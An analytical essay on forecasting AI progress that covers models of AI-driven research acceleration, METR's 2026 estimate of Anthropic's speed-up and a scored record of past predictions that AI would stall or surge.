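*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's three-stage model, which includes experiments and judgement. The first stage extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, allowing for slower growth in compute and for help from AI. In the second, AI systems develop *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher. In the third, they improve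 themselves without human researchers.

In this model, automating code brings diminishing gains because the extra programmers end up waiting for chips. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so only taste can keep the loop growing without more compute. With the median settings, taste alone isn't quite enough, because each doubling in research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

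The model replaced one that the same group had built for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later, and about two years of that difference came from modeling a smaller effect of AI on research. In the old model, doubling the speed of research in effect doubled the growth rate of software forever, whereas the new one allows for ideas getting harder to find.

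The 2026 revisions mostly changed the inputs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he shortened the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four. Another was that he lowered the horizon an AI system would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. No measurement supports either threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called this a huge weakness and added two other starting points: the speed-up AI gives programmers and the revenue of AI companies.

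METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, cuts the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight and drops time horizons entirely. It has two equations:

yearly change in S = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log K))

S is the efficiency of software, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. K is the effective compute at which f is one half, and v sets how fast f rises. Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task has twice as many people when AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as many when it does 99% of them.

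The model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. It assumes that AI never automates the last tasks, and that compute growth falls from 2.6-fold a year to twofold in 2030, then keeps falling. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Software progress in this model is less dramatic than that date suggests. Most simulations end with software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, an average improvement of two- to sixfold a year, compared with fivefold at the start. Even with AI doing 99% of research tasks, software improves at roughly its present speed or somewhat more slowly. Labour accounts for only 12% to 35% of research output, so multiplying it by 100 makes research at most about five times as fast. Most of that gain is offset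 because new ideas become harder to find and compute grows more slowly.

Kwa couldn't backtest the model, because AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to test it on.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

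That interval covers only statistical error. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other companies' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than the others. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

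Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration METR found. This is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can double in speed only if compute growth doubles or ε rises. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would explain the discrepancy because it would mean that labour matters after all. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, so the guess is less certain for that period.

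Anthropic's figures on code give a rough check. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per person if the code is as good as it used to be, though others at METR disagree.

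Suppose AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast solely by adding labour. If labour's share of research is 67%, Anthropic would need at least 2.2 times as much effective labour. If the share is 25%, it would need at least 8.4 times as much, which is more than the code figure that Anthropic considers too high. So either labour counts for more than METR's simpler model assumes, AI also improves the choice of experiments, or the true acceleration is smaller.

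The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecast after adopting the 1.7 speed-up figure from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched that speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

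Keeping the simulations that match the evidence means relying here on a few unusual runs of a model that has just failed, although the method is sound in principle. The result also depends heavily on one uncertain number. With the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found across all developers, AI's contribution would be about 1.3-fold, which would have been far less surprising. The group has also made the opposite error, overestimating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

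Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One measurement can't show whether it does. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but METR's finding covers about the next year. A ten-year forecast also has to cover the years when chips and money are likely to run short.

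### Whether progress must speed up or slow down around 2030

80,000 Hours and others argue that progress will slow around 2030, as compute and research staff grow more slowly, unless AI systems can do enough of the research to compensate. But systems that capable would also improve themselves, and progress would accelerate sharply. On this view, a forecaster should expect either very rapid progress or a marked slowdown, and give little probability to anything in between.

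The last step is the doubtful one, because a feedback loop can add to growth without running away. Suppose AI systems take over all research labour in 2030, just as compute growth halves. The amount of AI labour depends on both chips and algorithms, so it grows at g(C) + g(A). If labour's share of research is a and the rest is experiments, total research input grows at g(C) + a·g(A). Algorithmic progress settles at r times that rate, and solving for it gives

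g(A) = r·g(C)/(1 − a·r)

If a·r is below 1, the loop raises growth to a new steady rate. If a·r is 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. The need for experiments therefore raises the value of r required for an explosion, to about 1.5 with a labour share of 67% and to 4 with a share of 25%.

The table compares growth in effective compute after 2030 with growth before 2030, when compute grew fivefold a year and research staff grew 1.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' reasoning implies that growth in time horizons would speed up or slow down by the same proportion.

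| Returns to research (r) | Labour share 67% | Labour share 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% slower | 44% slower |
| 0.95 | 20% faster | 37% slower |
| 1.2 | 2.2 times as fast | 32% slower |
| 1.5 | runaway growth | 24% slower |
| 2 | runaway growth | 6% slower |

Without automation, growth would fall by 40% to 49% in every case. With automation, half of the ten results are within about a third of the present rate. The published central estimates of r that Tadepalli collects lie between 0.8 and 4, which doesn't rule out either runaway growth or a middle course. Progress at broadly today's pace would not be a coincidence, although an exact continuation of the trend would be.

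The calculation is rough. It gives long-run rates, which growth takes time to reach when a·r is close to 1, and it treats AI researchers as interchangeable with human ones. If AI takes over only part of the work, growth will be closer to the case without automation. If labour can't replace experiments at all, growth halves. Better research taste would make each experiment worth more and could push growth above the figures in the table.

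Progress could also speed up first and slow down later. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for three years and then every 14 months for seven, they would double 16 times by 2036, close to the 17.1 doublings from an unbroken seven-month trend. Someone looking only at the endpoints would see almost steady growth, even though the doubling time had roughly quadrupled.

A forecaster can include all these cases in one simulation by drawing r, the labour share and the path of compute from ranges, rather than assuming an explosion or a slowdown in advance. Evidence should narrow these ranges before 2030. If one company's compute grows more slowly for a year or two while its models keep improving at the old rate, labour's share is probably high and the loop is strong. If its models' progress slows along with its compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues' simpler rule is the better guide.

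## The record of predicted slowdowns in machine learning

People have predicted since the 1960s that progress in AI was about to slow or stop. Some of these predictions came true, some were too vague to judge, and several described a real limit that researchers later found a way around. Anyone who forecasts a slowdown or halt before 2036 can cite this record when told that such predictions always fail.

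### How to score a slowdown forecast

For each forecast, the scorer records the claim in the forecaster's own words, the quantity it concerns, the date by which it should come true, the mechanism behind it, and the outcome. The exact wording matters because people tend to remember a headline and forget the more careful text below it.

A forecast is right if the quantity did what the forecaster expected by the stated date, and wrong if it didn't. It is right about the mechanism but wrong about overall progress if the limit was real but capability kept growing by other means. It is too vague to score if no result so far could have counted against it, and not yet due if its date hasn't arrived.

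Undated forecasts are the hardest to score. Readers of *AI prediction case study 2* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013), which scores the claims of one early critic of AI, disagreed about whether "never" is a testable prediction. One reader thought it wasn't, and suggested splitting such claims into fixed periods and comparing each with the simple forecast that nothing will happen. Another replied that a single counterexample refutes a "never". The scores below follow the second reader, so an undated claim counts as wrong only if it called something impossible and somebody has since done it.

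### Dreyfus, Minsky and Papert, and Lighthill

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first famous case that AI had stalled. He described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that translated well.

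Dreyfus's explanation was that computers, unlike people, can't tolerate ambiguity. His example was the idea of "danger" in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer who tries to define the term fully ends up with a circular definition, while a human player makes it only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus therefore thought that digital computers could master simple formal tasks such as checkers but would make little progress in chess or go, and none in translation or riddles. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that further progress would need a different kind of machine, whose only prototype was the brain.

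For the next two decades, Dreyfus's forecast was better than those of most experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh find it astonishingly prescient for an outsider, and right for the right reasons, but fault him for pushing it to extremes. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and others now translate and solve riddles. Dreyfus had a point about method, since neural networks (programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples) do these things without any explicit definition of danger or of a word's meaning. But they run on digital computers, which he had ruled out, so he was wrong about overall progress.

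In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made a mathematical argument about simple neural networks. The simplest has one unit, which takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 if

w1·x1 + w2·x2 > θ

and 0 otherwise. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. With both inputs at 0 the output must be 0, so θ can't be negative. With only the first input on, w1 must be larger than θ, and with only the second on, so must w2. But then w1 + w2 is also larger than θ, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this.

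Minsky and Papert proved much more general limits for networks of this kind. They also guessed, wrongly, that adding layers wouldn't help. A first layer can detect "at least one input" and "both inputs", and a second can subtract the second result from the first, which solves the problem. Researchers later learned to train networks with many layers, and nearly all of today's leading systems descend from them. The theorems still hold, so this is another case in which the forecast was wrong even though the mechanism behind it was correct.

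The British mathematician James Lighthill wrote the survey that opens *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) for the Science Research Council after two months of reading and interviews. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly the building of robots that imitate people. He found respectable progress in the first two and was most disappointed by the third. His main technical reason, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods that solve toy problems become too slow for real ones.

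According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain models would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the "bridge" between the two areas. The first two expectations described the late 1990s reasonably well. But researchers never abandoned the bridge, and a single language model can now do many of the tasks that Lighthill wanted to leave to separate branches of engineering, including translation and theorem proving. Like Dreyfus, he identified a real obstacle for the programs he examined, in his case the combinatorial explosion, but wrongly predicted that the research would end.

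### The two AI winters

Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that most histories describe a first "AI winter" but disagree about its dates. One textbook dates the start of the trouble to 1966, when a critical review led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. Others start the winter around 1973, when the American defence research agency DARPA reduced its funding and Lighthill's report persuaded the British government to end support at all but two universities. A forecaster in 1973 would have had good reason to expect a bad decade for AI, but the computer scientist Nils Nilsson called the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

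The histories agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, found it growing explosively. When he joined a few years later, researchers were finding that their methods didn't carry over from simple demonstrations to larger problems.

The second slump followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and Japan had begun a ten-year project to build intelligent computers. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed outside narrow areas. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended without achieving its goal.

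Both winters were slumps in funding and confidence, which are easier to document than capability. Computer chess, one of the few abilities that people measured throughout, kept improving. The chess machine Belle reached master level in 1983, and Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Language and vision have no comparable record for those years, so nobody can say whether capability in those fields stalled or only grew slowly.

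Two of the forecasts deserve less credit as predictions because they helped cause the slump they predicted. Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's book, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. According to the overview published with Lighthill and colleagues, the Lighthill report caused a loss of confidence in Britain that lasted nearly a decade.

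### Early warnings about deep learning

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012 after such a network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The psychologist Gary Marcus warned of deep learning's limits that year, and by the end of 2017 leading researchers had begun to voice doubts too. On 18 December 2017 François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the programming library Keras, said that vision, speech and most other problems that deep learning had transformed had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017".

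Whether Chollet's remark was right depends on how progress is measured. The best systems' error on ImageNet, counting only their first guess, fell from about 37% in 2012 to 17% in 2017 and 9% in 2022. The error fell by 20 percentage points in the first five years and only eight in the next five, but it roughly halved both times. Chollet didn't specify a measure, so the remark is too vague to score. It was also about problems that deep learning had already largely solved, and the largest gains of the following years came in language.

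Marcus opened *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) with Chollet's remark, then made a much broader argument. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses. For example, it needed thousands or millions of examples where a person needs a few, and it broke down when the test data differed slightly from the training data. In one experiment he cites, adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems from 75% to 36%.

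These were accurate descriptions of the systems of 2017, and Marcus was careful to put "thus far" in the headings. Some of them went out of date quickly. He made up the word "schmister", defined it as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and pointed out that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a definition. In 2020 OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3 on almost exactly this task, and the model generally used invented words sensibly in new sentences after being given their definitions. But the forecast itself is too vague to score, because "may well be approaching" gives no date or quantity.

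A few months later, the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski predicted an AI winter in an article that VentureBeat (2018) republished. He was "pretty positive" that it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but compared its timing to that of a stock-market crash, which nobody can predict. Some of his evidence was weak, such as a fall in how often the AI researcher Andrew Ng posted on Twitter, from 0.8 posts a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018. He had a better technical argument based on image recognition, which had gained little from the last increases in computing power. He thought more compute would be useless without at least ten times as much data, and that only simulated games could supply that much.

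Language models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which nobody has to label and which the internet turned out to supply. Piekniewski had proposed training systems to predict their whole input, though for video, so he was closer to the solution than his conclusion suggests. No AI winter has come in the eight years since, which makes "sooner" look wrong, but he gave no date, so this prediction is again too vague to judge strictly.

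### Forecasts about cost and computing power

In December 2019, Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* collected pessimistic remarks by leading researchers. The most pessimistic came from Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, who had told *Wired* that "at some point we're going to hit the wall" and that in many ways the field already had. One reason he gave in the same interview, which can be checked, was that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year. It had reached seven figures, and he thought it could never reach nine or ten because nobody could afford that.

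Pesenti's forecast that training costs would not reach nine figures was wrong. Training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2025 and about a billion by 2026. He was right that tenfold annual growth couldn't last, since costs have grown about two- to threefold a year, but he badly underestimated how much companies would pay.

Neil Thompson and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They compared the performance of published systems with the computation used to build them and found that progress in every field they examined depended heavily on more computation. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable and that further progress would need much more efficient methods. In a later article, they estimated that halving the error on ImageNet takes more than 500 times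 as much computation.

Developers have since found more efficient methods and also spent far more money. The reasoning about cost still looks sound, and applying it to today's figures suggests that growth in training compute will slow by the early 2030s. But Thompson and colleagues never predicted that progress would stop even if researchers found better methods, and their timing is too vague to score because "rapidly becoming" doesn't specify a year.

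Compute for record-setting models appeared to double every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, an 11.5-fold increase each year. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showed that at this rate the largest model would soon cost more than the US economy produces. They predicted that the trend would break and that AI progress over the coming decade couldn't rely on compute alone.

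The forecast that growth in training compute would slow was correct. Compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, less than half the rate that had been called unsustainable. Algorithmic progress has supplied much of the remaining improvement, and capability has kept growing quickly, which is consistent with the forecast. A correct forecast about an input can therefore be of little help for predicting capability.

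### Marcus's 2022 forecast and his defence of it

Two months after Lohn and Musser's paper, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which became the best-known slowdown forecast of the decade. The title was wrong about AI progress. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates five months later, and the time horizons of the best models have since grown from minutes to more than a day.

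Marcus replies in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024) that critics are judging the wrong claim. He had argued that making models bigger wouldn't remove the obstacles to general intelligence. He had also called scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and written that predicting words well isn't the same as understanding them. He marks nearly every point in the essay "still true", but grants that there had been "obvious and immense progress" and that he would soften the essay's title slightly.

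This report card is flawed because many of its points could stay true however much AI improved. A system can become a hundred times more reliable and still sometimes make stupid errors, and no observation could contradict the claim that scaling laws *might* fail. One mark was also wrong, since Marcus wrote in 2024 that self-driving cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

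Marcus's case was stronger a year later. *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025) restated his claim as one about "pure scaling", meaning more data and compute for the same kind of language model. By then OpenAI was getting its largest gains from reasoning models, and Microsoft's chief executive and other former enthusiasts were also saying that scaling laws weren't laws of nature. Marcus had said in 2022 that developers would need new techniques, and they did. He conceded that GPT-4 had been one more enormous leap and that he hadn't foreseen how well OpenAI's Deep Research tool would work.

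Marcus deserves credit for this on the narrow claim, with two reservations. First, GPT-4 was mostly a product of scaling, so in March 2022 the wall was at least one large model further away than the title implied. Second, Marcus counts the new techniques as wins for his preferred approach, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, because DeepSeek used a rule-based program to check its model's answers during training, but the model itself is still a large neural network. Marcus seems to have been largely right about the mechanism and wrong about overall progress, though he would dispute the judgment about progress.

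In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus applies the same distinction to METR's time horizons. He points out that the chart covers only software tasks, and only at 50% success. He argues that recent gains probably owe much to tools such as code interpreters and may not carry over to work that no program can check. Later findings support this last point. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam found a similar gap in figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

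The 2026 article also includes a numerical forecast, whereas most of Marcus's earlier forecasts had no numbers. He expected Anthropic's new model Mythos to complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the paid freelance projects in a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and put two other leading models at about 21%. Those are different models, so their scores don't settle his forecast, but they do contradict the broader reading that AI would stay below 20% for long.

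### From the reports of November 2024 to early 2026

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that the largest developers were gaining less than they had hoped from bigger training runs. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

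OpenAI's figures on prediction error show that the reports were right about pretraining, but capability improved faster anyway. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 a month after the reports, and Wildeford, in *GPT-5* (2025), recalls that the results were well beyond what anyone had anticipated. Pretraining gains recovered in early 2026, so the reports' description of pretraining was out of date within about 15 months.

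The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off another round of disappointment. Its time horizon was only about a quarter longer than that of the previous best model, and its horizon at 80% reliability was just 25 minutes. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter called β-redex compared the 80% figure with a faster-than-exponential forecast from *AI 2027*, which reached about four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold by then. This is one of the few sceptical forecasts with a quantity and a date, and it was right. Claude Opus 4.5, the last major model METR measured that year, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

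Ryan Greenblatt made a longer forecast in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year he had thought that models might reach eight-hour horizons by August, but progress was much slower. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, and he expected them to double about every 170 days over the following two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He was forecasting a slowdown from the 2025 rate, though the new rate would still be faster than the long-run trend, and he explicitly took the evidence as a reason to expect continued progress.

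The forecast looks too slow so far, since Kinniment and colleagues found a recent doubling time of about 110 days. A direct comparison is less decisive. On METR's January 2026 tasks, the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 over six months implies a doubling time of about 100 days, but the second measurement is uncertain enough to be consistent with 170 days. The forecast isn't due until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

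Some people went much further and concluded from GPT-5 that AI had hit a wall. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* responds that even if current methods stopped producing gains, there are many other approaches to try. It quotes the investor Paul Graham, who observed that AI insiders believe they need several new discoveries to reach AGI and expect to make them because they have made them at a steady rate before. That is a reasonable inference from the past decade, though it would have been a poor one in 1973.

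The early 2026 forecast was that growth in time horizons would slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027, because reinforcement learning had limited room to take a larger share of training compute. Its share did become a majority, but growth hadn't slowed by November. The prediction for 2026 was therefore probably wrong, and the one for 2027 can't be judged for another year. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, which implied an earlier and sharper slowdown, proved wrong within weeks.

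### Forecasts of fast progress that failed

Optimists have an equally bad record over long periods. Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true after 40 years. The theorem prediction took about 39, until a program in 1996 proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Both took about four times as long as he had predicted. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would begin in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

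Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how foolish the early optimists were. People often quote Minsky as promising in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the magazine article that quoted him is full of errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

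In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus wrote in 2022, and again in 2024, that it hadn't replaced a single radiologist. That reply is about employment, so it doesn't directly test Hinton's prediction, which was about ability. But five years was clearly too short for deep learning to become able to do a radiologist's whole job.

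Self-driving cars are the clearest recent example of forecasts that were too optimistic. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away. He was wrong about ten times in a row. Tesla also promised a drive across the United States without human help, and missed the date. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, years later than the industry had expected.

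### What the record can prove

The famous slowdown forecasts aren't a random sample, because people collect the ones that failed. A forecaster who correctly predicted a dull year for speech recognition in 1991 isn't on anyone's list. Suppose half of all slowdown forecasts fail and people are nine times as likely to remember a failure as a success. Then 90% of the remembered forecasts will be failures. The same bias affects lists of failed optimistic forecasts. Muehlhauser found a related bias in a well-known collection of AI forecasts, where about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups of people, many of whom knew one another.

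The deep-learning forecasts also overlap, because they all concerned the same trend. Between 2017 and 2024, people suggested at least seven times that deep learning was nearing its limits. If progress had stopped in 2020, Marcus, Piekniewski and Pesenti would all have looked right. The fact that progress outlasted all seven suggestions is therefore weaker evidence against the sceptics than it would be if the suggestions had been independent. If each had independently had an even chance of being right, the chance of all seven failing would have been under 1%.

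It is better to count the years without a stall than the number of failed predictions. If a stall had a fixed chance h of starting in any year, the probability of none starting in the nine years since Chollet's remark would be (1 − h)^9. At h = 10% that is 39%, so nine years of progress is not surprising. The probability falls below 5% only if h is above about 28%. Yet a 10% yearly chance would still give a 65% chance that a stall begins within the next ten years. The failed forecasts therefore count heavily against anyone who says every year that a stall is imminent, and much less against someone who thinks one is likely by 2036.

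A sceptic's single success doesn't prove much either. Commenters on *AI prediction case study 2* called Dreyfus a stopped clock who would have said "never" to almost anything, so he was bound to be right whenever progress was slow. The reply was that Dreyfus had also given correct reasons. This is a good reason to grade a forecast's mechanism separately from its outcome.

Sceptics were often right about the limits of the methods of their time. Search did run into combinatorial explosion, labelled images did run short, and pretraining did deliver smaller gains for a while. Their usual mistake was to assume that no other method would take over. The time this takes has varied widely. Machine translation needed decades to recover from the disappointments of the 1960s, while OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months before the November 2024 reports that gains from pretraining were slowing.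 A forecaster who finds a real limit today still has to estimate how long a replacement will take, and these cases are too few and too different to give a reliable average.

The table gives the verdicts, with the optimistic forecasts at the end.

| Forecast | Claim | Date given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers are near their limit in chess, translation and similar tasks | None | Right about the mechanism, wrong about overall progress |
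| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Neural networks with more layers will be as limited as simple ones | None | Right about the mechanism, wrong about overall progress |
| Lighthill and colleagues, 1973 | Researchers will abandon general robot-building | About 1998 | Right about the mechanism, wrong about overall progress |
| Chollet, 2017 | Diminishing returns in vision and speech | 2016–2017 | Too vague: depends on the scale |
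| Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | None | Too vague |
| Piekniewski in VentureBeat, 2018 | An AI winter is coming | None | Too vague |
| Pesenti in Mind Matters, 2019 | Nobody will afford experiments costing nine figures | None | Wrong |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Progress along current lines is becoming unsustainable | None | Right about the mechanism, too vague about timing |
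| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Compute cannot keep doubling every 3.4 months | Within the decade | Right |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Already happening | Right about the mechanism, wrong about overall progress |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Larger training runs bring smaller gains | Already happening | Right about pretraining until early 2026, wrong about overall progress |
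| β-redex in tdo, 2025 | No eightfold rise in the 80% time horizon after GPT-5 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | Time horizons will double every 170 days or so | August 2027 | Not yet due; too slow so far |
| Forecast of early 2026 | Time horizons will return to seven-month doublings | 2027 | Not yet due; no slowdown by November 2026 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion and prove an important theorem | 1967 | Wrong by about 30 years |
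| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion will begin | 1978 | Wrong |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021; ability and employment are disputed since |
| Musk, 2015–2025 | Full self-driving is about a year away | Each following year | Wrong repeatedly |

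## Whether continued progress or a stall should be the default assumption

Many slowdown forecasts have failed, but a forecaster can't use that fact alone to predict progress from 2026 onwards. They also need a *default assumption*, which is what they assume about a trend before hearing specific reasons for it to change. People usually argue about the default by asking who has the burden of proof, a phrase they use in at least three senses.

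### What "burden of proof" can mean

Assigning the burden of proof is a useful way to settle a debate when neither side has good evidence, but a forecaster has to give a probability even when nobody has proved anything. A sceptic's failure to prove that a stall is coming is not evidence that progress will continue.

The burden of proof can also be a starting probability that evidence has to overcome. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, uses it this way in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) to examine the common reaction that forecasts of transformative AI (roughly, AI that can automate scientific and technological progress) are too wild to believe. He gave such AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. An Open Philanthropy report had estimated the chance of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it,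 how much labour and computing they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. Its best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to move from one such probability to the other. It multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 13% to 50% for 2060 takes evidence that is 6.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Going from 8% to 10% for 2036 takes a ratio of only 1.3. Karnofsky concluded that the burden of proof wasn't enormous. But the report's range for 2036 ran from 1% to 18%, and someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 11 to reach 10%.

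The third sense is a standard of care for decisions in which one mistake does more harm than the other. If preparing for fast progress costs C and would prevent a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of fast progress is above C/L. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so a government can reasonably prepare for something it thinks unlikely. Karnofsky appeals to the stakes in this way when he says people shouldn't ignore claims just because no expert consensus supports them.

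The assumption of fast progress has drawbacks too. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, complains that people working to reduce the risk of catastrophe put too much effort into plans that help if AGI arrives within ten years, and too little into plans that help if it takes longer. Either way, the stakes are a reason to act differently, but they don't change how likely fast progress is.

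### Trends that officials wrongly expected to flatten

In the May 2026 article that criticised the sigmoid forecast, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts the burden on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level of capability. If they have a model of AI progress, they should explain it and say how it accounts for factors such as data-centre growth and better algorithms. If they regard AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

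One of his examples is solar power. The IEA publishes scenarios for the coming decades in its annual World Energy Outlook, and the researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the solar scenarios against what happened. In edition after edition, the scenarios showed yearly installations staying roughly flat from the start, while actual installations kept climbing. The 2018 baseline had yearly installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 634 gigawatts in 2025.

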